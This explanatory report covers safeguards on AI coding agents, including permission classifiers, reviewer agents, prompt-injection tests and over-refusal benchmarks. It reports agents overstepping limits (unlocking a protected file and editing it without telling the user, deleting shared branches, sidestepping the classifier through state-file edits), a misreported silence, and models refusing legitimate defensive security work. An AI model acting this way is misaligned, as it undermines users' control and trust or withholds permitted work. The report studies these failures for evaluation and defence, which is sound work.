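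*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Google of probes that detect requests for offensive cybersecurity work. Existing probe designs performed badly when inputs changed from short to long. New ways of combining the token scores helped with length, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as multi-turn conversations. Pairing a probe with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy while using little compute.

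Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also combines probes with separate classifiers. A lightweight check screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more computationally intensive one, which examines each response together with the conversation that led to it. The context helps with code because a function that looks harmless by itself may complete a harmful program from earlier in the conversation. Anthropic reported that the system used one-fortieth of the computation of its baseline and refused 0.05% of production traffic.

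That refusal rate isn't a good estimate for a cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic developed the system mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons, which come up far less often in ordinary programming than passwords, permissions and network connections do.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

OpenAI's newer models have stricter limits on some kinds of work than GPT-5.3-Codex, which made high-risk dual-use help available by default to logged-in users. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, the level above High, for cybersecurity, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. At launch, OpenAI limited the public model to defensive tasks such as secure code review and blocked it from creating exploits.

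OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the updated GPT-6.2 Astra and another model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and includes tests to help determine whether their cybersecurity capabilities are Critical. The February recall and precision figures came from a different model and an earlier version of the monitoring policy, so they shouldn't be treated as error rates for GPT-6.2 Astra.

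The classifier can also behave differently in products that use the same model. OpenAI applies different safeguards in Codex and in its API, which other companies use to build on its models. One coding tool might therefore block a request that another allows. OpenAI warns that it is still calibrating the API safeguards and that they may occasionally flag legitimate security work.

Some API customers have an agreement that OpenAI will not retain their data. For them, OpenAI adds checks on individual requests, presumably because it has less history to review later. If the response is streaming, OpenAI can block it partway through. In ChatGPT, Codex and the API, some requests also trigger a further check that delays the response. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about this check does not by itself mean the company has found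 a violation.

Anthropic still applies two levels of safeguards to one model. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5.1 is available for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in high-risk, dual-use areas such as cybersecurity and biology.

Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2 and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When those safeguards flag a query, the system often sends it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that using Fable models requires 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring. The company can therefore look for patterns across several sessions that a classifier receiving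 one request at a time would miss.

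## Checking each action against what the user asked for

A classifier that detects cyberattacks won't stop an agent from deleting a colleague's work while it tidies a repository. The user and the request are both legitimate, but the agent takes a step that nobody authorised. Researchers call this an overeager action.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a typical case. An agent was partway through a large refactor, a reorganisation of code that should not change its behaviour, when an edit to one file failed. The agent correctly concluded that the file was read-only. The project's instructions included a policy on protected files, but the agent unlocked the file, made its edits, carried on through five more files and never told the user.

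The older safeguard is to ask the user to approve each command or edit. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts, and that people who get many of them stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier handles most of these approvals instead. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

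### Which actions reach the classifier

Auto mode puts each tool call into one of three tiers, and the classifier runs only on tier 3.

| Tier | Actions | Example from the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tools that can't change anything, and actions that the user's own rules allow | Reading the login code |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | Resetting the lockout counter in the code |
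| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, new subagents and files outside the project | Deleting a branch |

The user's own rules could undermine this arrangement. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, according to Anthropic. Many had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any command. Auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is on but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

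Inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task the main agent invented would look fully authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it. The classifier also reviews the subagent's actions at the end, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it, but can then only attach a warning.

Anthropic also tested giving the classifier more or less than the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Adding the agent's prose and the tools' results made it worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the longer transcript was harder to follow and the agent's own account had more influence on the decision. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

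### How the classifier handles "clean up old branches"

Suppose the shop's developer has fixed the lockout bug and types "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a project's history. Some exist only on the developer's computer, while others are on a server shared with colleagues. In an incident from Anthropic's log, an agent given this request listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

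Listing the branches changes nothing, so the classifier should let it through. The delete command goes to the classifier's fast first stage, which is instructed to lean towards blocking and outputs a single yes or no. If this stage flags the command, a second stage receives the same prompt, except that the final instruction is to reason carefully before deciding. Most of the prompt is already in the model's cache, so the second stage needs less computation.

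The classifier then works through the case in roughly this order:

1. **Effect.** It determines what the command would really do. If the agent had put the deletion inside a script with a harmless name, the classifier would have to judge the contents of the script.
2. **Block rules.** Auto mode has more than twenty by default. They cover irreversible destruction and changes to shared resources that the agent didn't create, and deleting branches from the server could match both.
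3. **Exceptions.** The default list is short. It allows the agent to install packages the project already declares and to push work to the session's own branch, but not to delete other branches.
4. **User intent.** The developer asked for a clean-up without mentioning the server or defining "old", and may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The classifier therefore blocks the command.

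The classifier checks user intent last, so a clear request can override most block rules. If the developer had typed "delete lockout-test and lockout-old from the server", the same kind of command should pass. By August 2026, Anthropic had added "hard denies", a category of actions the classifier should never approve even if the user asks, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

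After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the decision. It could delete only the local branches whose work is already in the main version, or it could list the candidates and ask. But if the agent lists six branches in its prose and the developer replies "yes", the classifier receives the "yes" without the list. A reply that names the branches would give the classifier much better evidence of consent.

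After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for manual approval. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, so it ends the process.

### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic published results for the fast stage alone and for both stages together. The classifier was running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time.

| Test set | Error | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
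|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

As with OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor, the second stage can't catch anything the first stage missed. On real traffic, it released about 95% of the false alarms, cutting them from roughly 850 calls to 40. It also released about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had correctly flagged.

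That looks like a good trade for everyday use, although even a 0.4% error rate adds up over a long session. A false positive usually leads to just one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries something else. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 10,000 calls were file reads or other actions that skip the classifier. If many were, the false positive rate for shell commands alone would be higher than 0.4%.

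#### Mistaking a related request for consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might type "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, which is a set of changes waiting for review. The agent then force-pushes, overwriting the branch's history on the server. The classifier treats the user's request as approval without checking whether it covers overwriting history.

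An earlier approval can mislead the classifier in the same way. A developer who let the agent delete one test branch an hour ago has not approved deleting every branch with "test" in its name. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A stricter rule would presumably block many actions that users had approved in loose language, which is how most people give instructions.

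#### What 52 cases can show

A 17% miss rate on 52 actions is about nine misses. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be half the published figure or nearly double it. The rise from 6.6% to 17% amounts to only five or six more misses.

Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to recognise.

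Anthropic describes auto mode as a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, and arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action. The company tried to find out that summer how many developers belong to the second group.

### Comparing auto mode with human reviewers

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on several paid plans and published a study of how well people review commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for coding sessions in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

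The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic's figures give the following breakdown.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked only six commands that auto mode missed, so asking the human as well would have added very little protection here. Testers also became less careful over time. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

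The gap is too large to dismiss, but the testers probably did worse than developers would at work, because they weren't using their own code and a bad command threatened nothing they cared about. However, they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, although they didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of different commands. If the vendor used the same few commands many times, the 89% reflects far fewer than 1,053 separate judgements.

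The commands in this study were clearly dangerous, whereas the difficult cases for auto mode are ordinary commands that go slightly beyond a vague request. The 11% miss rate therefore doesn't show that auto mode had improved on the 17% from March.

#### Evidence from real sessions

Everyday use gives some support to the idea that people approve prompts without reading them carefully. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Inattention may explain only part of that difference. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, while a plan has many details a user could disagree with.

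Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But developers chose their own modes and may have switched to manual approval for riskier work. One engineer at the payroll company Gusto, for example, checks each tool call by hand when working on production infrastructure (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*).

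Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by adding artificial attacks to records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the repository and stricter rules on sharing data. Across all of Apollo's attacks, including a set that Anthropic never received, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

#### The missing false positive rate

All these August results concern harmful actions. They mean little without a matching false positive rate, and Anthropic published no new one. Its latest figure is 0.4%, from March, which predates the extra rules and context.

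Vorwerck reports that one team at Gusto found that about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May included at least one denial. This figure is a rough substitute for a false positive rate, but it can't be converted into one because some of the denials were presumably correct and one session can contain hundreds of actions.

### An independent test with vague requests

In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a far worse result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old build files, in which the goal was clear but the permitted targets or the possible damage was not. They compared each action that changed something with a list of what the task allowed. Of the actions outside the permitted scope, 81.0% went ahead (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

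Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from actions the classifier never checked. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project, which belong to tier 2. When the expected command-line tool wasn't available for a clean-up, agents often edited the file that recorded the system's state instead, which had the same effect as running the command but skipped the classifier. The miss rate on those clean-up tasks was 92.9%.

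That explains only a small part of the gap, because the classifier also missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it did check. It blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions and 29.7% of the out-of-scope ones, so on these tasks a block gave almost no information about whether the agent had overstepped.

The rest of the difference comes mainly from the choice of cases. Somebody had already recognised each of Anthropic's 52 actions as going too far, while Ji and colleagues deliberately made the boundaries vague. Ji and colleagues don't regard the two results as contradictory. Their figure is a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, but it is relevant to anyone who leaves an agent alone with a loosely worded clean-up task.

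#### Rules that the user never stated

A November follow-up suggests that the checkers often lacked the rule they needed. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, a similar agent. They counted only actions that reached each product's checker, so their miss rates are comparable to the 70.3% above, not the 81%.

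| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The Claude Code figures are especially uncertain. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions again, the classifier missed 10 in one run and 16 in another.

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of any earlier command. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. It is debatable whether the checker is wrong to approve deleting someone else's files in that case. Anthropic's instructions treat anything the agent chooses for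 itself as unauthorised, which would favour a block, but a classifier that doesn't receive command output may be unable to tell who owns a file.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, such as files in the development environment belonging to a particular person and project. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false-block rate from 42% to 2%. Codex's miss rate fell from 92% to between 20% and 26% in two runs. These are best-case figures, because the added sentences came from the answer key and real users may state their limits incompletely or wrongly.

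Anthropic found that its classifier did worse when it was given tool results together with the agent's prose, even though it can't identify job "abc123" without the results. The experiment by Yang and colleagues, which used one checking procedure with a range of models, helps explain why. Tool results didn't reduce misses when the request left the scope unstated. Knowing that a job belongs to Maria helps only if the checker also knows that Maria's jobs are off limits. Once the scope was explicit, adding the results cut the miss rate on job cancellations from 60% to 4%.

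Using a stronger model as the checker didn't solve the problem. When Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but the stronger model had refused every second-stage request, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On 224 legitimate actions from a separate set of tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026, but it uses a different rule for which actions to review. Codex normally works in a sandbox, where the operating system restricts where the agent can write and whether it can use the network. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate reviewer agent examines only requests to go beyond those limits. If the shop's developer asked Codex to clean up old branches, deleting them from the server would need network access, so it would normally trigger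 a review. A shell command that deleted files inside the project might not trigger one, because the sandbox already permits it.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a check | Lookups and edits to project files | Anything the sandbox permits, including shell commands |
| Checker receives | User messages and tool calls | User messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
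| Stops the agent after | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

The reviewer can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It could look up who owns a job before letting the agent cancel it, which Anthropic's classifier can't do. But hostile text in a tool's output can reach the reviewer directly, and the agent's updates may influence its decision. Neither company has published a test that measures the effect of this choice alone on real work.

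Users can override a denial by selecting the exact action for one retry. The reviewer then receives the override as context, but it can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users authorise that kind of action.

#### OpenAI's results

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how rarely auto-review interrupts people. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of those denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

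On a sample of actions from March that users had approved, the reviewer agreed 99.1% of the time. Some of the other 0.9% may have been correct denials, since people approve commands they don't understand, which is partly why OpenAI built Auto-review. The rate covers only actions that cross the sandbox boundary, so it isn't directly comparable to auto mode's 0.4%.

The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in artificial cases covering unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Anthropic's 17% miss rate came from real cases, which may have been more ambiguous. The 90.3% figure describes the April version of the reviewer, which used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting.

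In the test by Yang and colleagues, Codex approved 93% of out-of-scope actions when users hadn't stated the limits. It still approved some after the limits were added, and its records suggest one reason. Its reviewer rates how well the user authorised an action and how much damage the action could do. In one run with explicit limits, it blocked all 46 actions that it rated as poorly authorised and high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated as poorly authorised and medium-risk. For 15 of those 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. A developer who has ruled out touching a colleague's files would probably object to even a small or reversible change to them.

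Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on prompt injection, in which hostile text in a web page or file is meant to redirect the agent. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each in July. Without permission checks, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against three Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. With checks, none succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Auto-review therefore prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Auto mode had almost none to prevent, so the test compares the models more than the checkers.

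#### The July 2026 rollback

A change to the reviewer's prompt can quickly alter its decisions. OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line program on 9 July 2026, according to *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (Tech Dev Notes, 2026), a page on a release-tracking site. Four days later, version 0.144.2 restored the reviewer's earlier policy, request format and tool behaviour. OpenAI's release note, quoted in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026), attributes the rollback to "a prompting regression", meaning that a prompt change had made something worse. Guardian is the reviewer's name in Codex's source code.

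Vaughan reports that the new prompt made the reviewer treat ordinary pushes to private repositories as attempts to steal data. That would explain the quick reversal, but the quoted note contains no list or count of the affected actions. According to the note, OpenAI restored the earlier request format and reviewer tools along with the earlier policy wording, which makes it harder to blame any one instruction. The Trajectory Labs comparison used version 0.144.5, released after the rollback, and OpenAI had already updated Auto-review again by the time Anthropic published the results in August.

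### Training agents not to undo the user's edits

Ordinary edits inside the project skip both auto mode's classifier and Auto-review, so preventing bad edits there depends largely on the agent's own model. A common hazard is the user editing the same files as the agent. Suppose the shop's developer raises the limit on failed logins from five to ten while the agent is repairing the counter. The agent finds a change it didn't make, assumes something has gone wrong and restores the old version of the file.

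OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered conflicting edits from the user. While training GPT-5.3-Codex with reinforcement learning, it therefore had a second model play a user who made such edits during the task, and rewarded the agent for finishing without reverting them. OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex program to clarify these conflicts with the user before continuing, and created a test of whether the model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions.

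Rewarding an agent for leaving edits alone could teach it to keep a user's mistakes. If the developer accidentally typed a limit of 100 instead of 10, the agent would do best to point this out rather than silently restore the old limit or build on the wrong one. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose users also change the code, labels keeping a conflicting user edit and incorrectly replacing an edit as separate failures. OpenAI's added instruction to ask about conflicts addresses the same problem.

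Training hasn't eliminated accidental deletion either. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), the model had tried to create a temporary folder by changing the setting programs use to find the user's home folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with both the sandbox and Auto-review switched off. By default, Codex can't write outside the project without approval, so a command to delete the home folder would have failed or gone to a reviewer.

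## Measuring false positives on legitimate software work

Testers measure false positives by giving an agent a set of legitimate tasks, such as fixing a login page, and counting how many the model refuses or a classifier blocks. The share refused or blocked can range from almost none to almost all for a single model, depending on the tasks.

### Building a test

The choice of test tasks depends on what the result is for. A random sample of real requests gives the best estimate of how often programmers are wrongly blocked. Testers can find weak spots more efficiently by collecting legitimate tasks that look suspicious, such as the online shop's script that submits forty wrong passwords to its own test server. The error rate on such a collection will be much higher than in everyday use.

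A tester can use both kinds of task by weighting the results. Suppose 95% of the shop's requests are ordinary and 5% involve security, and the agent wrongly refuses 0.1% of the ordinary requests and 10% of the others:

Overall rate = 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

Security work would account for about five in six of the wrongful refusals, even though it makes up only a twentieth of the requests. The 0.6% figure would therefore badly understate how often a developer who works on the login page every day would be wrongly refused.

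Next, someone has to label each task as legitimate or not, preferably before seeing how the agent responds. This is easy for renaming a variable but harder for writing a working exploit that a security team has permission to use, since Anthropic deliberately blocks such requests for most users. One solution is to label separately whether the user is entitled to do the work and whether Anthropic's policy allows it.

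Published frameworks can make the labels more consistent. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a request by its technical content instead of its stated purpose, which a tester usually can't verify. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* gives criteria for which offensive security tasks an agent should refuse and a method for testing agents in benign and adversarial conditions.

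The test should run the whole product, including the harness, the system prompt and any separate classifiers, because changing only the harness can change the results substantially. In *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna solved 71.9% of a set of tasks in Codex but only 34.5% in Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. Those are success rates, not refusal rates, but the two agents probably also read different files and run different commands, which changes what a classifier receives.

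#### Refusals and technical failures

An agent can fail a task without a refusal, for example by running out of time, losing its connection or writing code that doesn't work. To identify refusals, the tester has to check the session log for a refusal message or a safety error from the provider's servers. Davidovich and colleagues discarded and reran attempts in which the provider, the harness or the test environment had malfunctioned. They kept attempts that a safety system had stopped, because a paying customer would experience those as failures too.

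The program that grades the agent's work can also be wrong. In one task from Davidovich and colleagues, the agent had to build the database program SQLite under strict security restrictions. The grader failed all 36 attempts because it looked for SQLite only in the standard locations. When the researchers had it also check the folder named in the task, 80.6% of the attempts passed. A tester who mistook the original failures for refusals would have wrongly reported that the agent refused this legitimate task every time.

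Searching responses for phrases such as "I can't" is an easy way to find refusals, but it would also match "I can't reproduce the bug" and could miss a response that politely explains the general idea and leaves out the code. A language model can classify such cases more flexibly, but it also makes mistakes, so a person should check a sample of its classifications.

#### What to count

The false positive rate also depends on the unit being counted, such as actions or sessions. Suppose the agent repairs the lockout bug in a session of 200 harmless actions. A classifier wrongly blocks one test run, and the agent tries again and finishes the job.

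| Unit | What the tester counts | Rate in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Messages from the user that the agent refused | 0% |
| Action | Harmless actions that the classifier blocked | 0.5% |
| Task | Tasks that failed because of a block | 0% |
| Session | Sessions with at least one wrongful block | 100% |

The action rate is useful to engineers who adjust the classifier, but someone who leaves an agent running overnight cares more about the task rate.

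### Prompts that sound malicious

CyberSecEval, a collection of security tests for language models, includes 750 benign prompts that ask for code someone could mistake for part of an attack. In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested their PurpCode model on these prompts, replacing the original text-matching method with a language-model judge, which they considered more accurate.

The researchers also built their own set, XSCode, from shorter and plainer coding requests. They generated about 5,000 candidates using keywords from a public catalogue of software weaknesses, then used a language model to remove those that sounded unnatural or expressed a preference about security. Six graduate students spent a total of 24 hours choosing 589 prompts from the more than 3,000 that remained.

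| Model | CyberSecEval prompts answered | XSCode prompts answered with secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.1% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| PurpCode-32B | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| o4-mini | 92.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.2% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.5% | 87.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 has the best score on CyberSecEval and the worst on XSCode, probably because XSCode also counts an answer as a failure if a code analyser finds a security hole in it. A model could answer every prompt and still score 85%, so subtracting the XSCode score from 100% does not give a false positive rate. The prompts would make a good test of over-refusal if testers counted refusals separately.

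CyberSecEval is better at detecting models that react to suspicious wording. Qwen3-32B failed to answer 22.5% of the prompts appropriately, which is probably too many to be chance. Small differences mean much less, since the gap between PurpCode and o4-mini is only one or two prompts. Programmers seldom make requests like these, so Claude Sonnet 4's 3.9% failure rate doesn't show how often it would refuse everyday work.

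Ordinary repository tasks, such as the 731 that Wu and colleagues used to test their prompt rules, resemble programmers' daily work, and almost any safety refusal on them is an error. But so few of them look suspicious that a tester needs a large number to find any errors at all.

All three sets also share a weakness in how these researchers used them, because the model gave a single response without using tools. The six models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents.

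### Requests from people defending real systems

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests that people wrote under pressure during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All 2,390 conversations were legitimate by design, but the models refused 291 of them (12.2%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

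The refusal rate varied even more by type of work. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (tightening a computer's settings against attack) and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. They refused none of the requests about reading logs.

Campbell and colleagues also compared requests by wording:

| Requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Without security terms | 11.2% |
| With terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" | 30.5% |
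| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| The same requests with that statement removed | 13.7% |
| With both security terms and a statement of authorisation | 50.0% |

The blue team is the defending side. Requests that stated permission were refused nearly twice as often as those that didn't. This may be because people mention permission mainly when they ask for something risky. But when the requests were rewritten without the statement, most of the difference disappeared even though the tasks stayed the same, which is good evidence that riskier tasks aren't the whole explanation. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the statement may signal that a request is sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks.

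Some of these comparisons involve few cases. Judging from the published percentages, only about 130 conversations included a statement of authorisation, and only about ten of those also used security terms. The 50% figure therefore comes from roughly five refusals.

The same arithmetic suggests that only about 36 of the 291 refused requests contained any of the listed security terms. To find out what else mattered, Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored each program by how often it ranked a refused request above an answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. A program given only the security terms and statements of authorisation scored 0.572, while one given a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. Removing a few alarming words would therefore prevent only a minority of the refusals.

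The 12.2% figure is high partly because Campbell and colleagues counted vague advice and suggestions to consult a professional as refusals. They identified refusals by searching for common phrases, and tested models from 2024 in single exchanges without tools. If current agents reacted to authorisation in the same way, a note in the online shop's instruction file about owning the login code could backfire. But newer models may make the opposite mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than Mythos 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

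Models also differ in how closely their security refusals are tied to their other refusals. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) describes experiments on 24 models in which researchers weakened an internal pattern associated with refusing. In the models most affected, refusals of cybercrime requests fell more than other refusals. The researchers aimed to remove refusals for authorised attack testing rather than count wrongful ones, but the variation between models is another reason not to apply one model's error rate to another.

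### Anthropic's tests in Claude Code

Anthropic tests its models as coding agents before release. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published on 30 June 2026, describes a test with 61 malicious requests that the model should refuse and 61 dual-use or benign ones that it should help with. The malicious requests include writing malware and secretly monitoring someone. The others include scanning a network, testing a website for flaws and analysing the results of a penetration test. The model has Claude Code's usual tools and system prompt, and each request runs ten times.

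The table combines those results with the ones in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July.

| Model | System card | Malicious requests refused | Dual-use and benign requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | June | 76.60% | 97.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June and July | 92.37% | 91.55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June and July | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 95.24% | 94.84% |
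| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 89.42% | 99.82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 89.00% | 99.82% |

Sonnet 5 refused many more malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6, but the failure rate on permitted requests rose from 2.67% to 8.45%. Anthropic describes this as an increase in over-refusal. Opus 5 failed only about one of its 610 runs on permitted requests, but it refused slightly fewer malicious requests than Sonnet 5.

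Part of the gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 may come from changes to the test. Opus 4.8's reported failure rate on permitted requests fell from 5.16% to 0.18% in less than four weeks, although the model was the same. Anthropic attributes such differences to updates to the test. The scores for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 are identical to two decimal places in both documents, which would be unlikely if Anthropic had rerun all the tests.

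Running each request ten times shows how consistently a model responds, but the test covers only 61 permitted requests. Even a model that handled all of them correctly could wrongly refuse nearly 5% of the wider range of requests they represent.

Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards that customers may encounter, so the scores measure only the model's own decisions. This matters most for Mythos 5, because Fable 5 is the same model with strict classifiers added.

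Anthropic tested the classifiers separately. For Opus 5, it sampled real cybersecurity conversations from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to select those that were purely defensive. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did. This test is more realistic than one using invented prompts, but selecting purely defensive conversations leaves out mixed ones, such as a repair to the shop's password check that turns into a search for similar flaws.

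The improvement also coincided with a policy change. Anthropic now lets Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks searches in compiled programs, which people more often examine when planning an attack. When a company permits more, its classifier can block less legitimate work without getting better at telling permitted requests from prohibited ones. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic increased the safety margin and still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

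### Complete products on command-line tasks

*Permission Denied*, published in August 2026, comes closer to measuring what customers experience. Davidovich and colleagues at Accomplish AI mainly wanted to know how ordinary corporate security restrictions affect coding agents. They tested 12 combinations of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling software and setting up a web server. The providers' safety systems stayed on throughout.

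Each combination attempted every task three times at each of three levels of restriction, for 9,612 scored attempts. At the "control" level, the agent had full administrator rights, unrestricted internet access and permission to write anywhere. The next level removed only the administrator rights. The strictest level also limited the agent to a list of approved websites and made most of the file system read-only. Control is the most useful level for studying safety interventions, because no local restriction could have caused a failure.

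Safety systems interrupted 98 attempts, all by five of the 12 combinations:

| Intervention | Model | Attempts affected | Attempts ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response cut off because of a possible cybersecurity risk | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43 | 18 |
| Refusal because of a cybersecurity topic | Claude Opus 5 | 38 | 38 |
| Refusal citing the general usage policy | Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Refusal by Fable 5's safeguards | Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 |
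| Refusal citing restrictions on harmful cyber content | Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 1 |

Whether an interruption ended the attempt depended largely on the harness. When OpenAI's servers cut off a response, Codex reconnected and retried. It finished 25 of the 43 affected attempts this way, and 23 of those passed. Claude Code didn't retry after a refusal, so every refusal ended the attempt. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was therefore 5.4% counting every flagged attempt and 2.2% counting only those that ended early.

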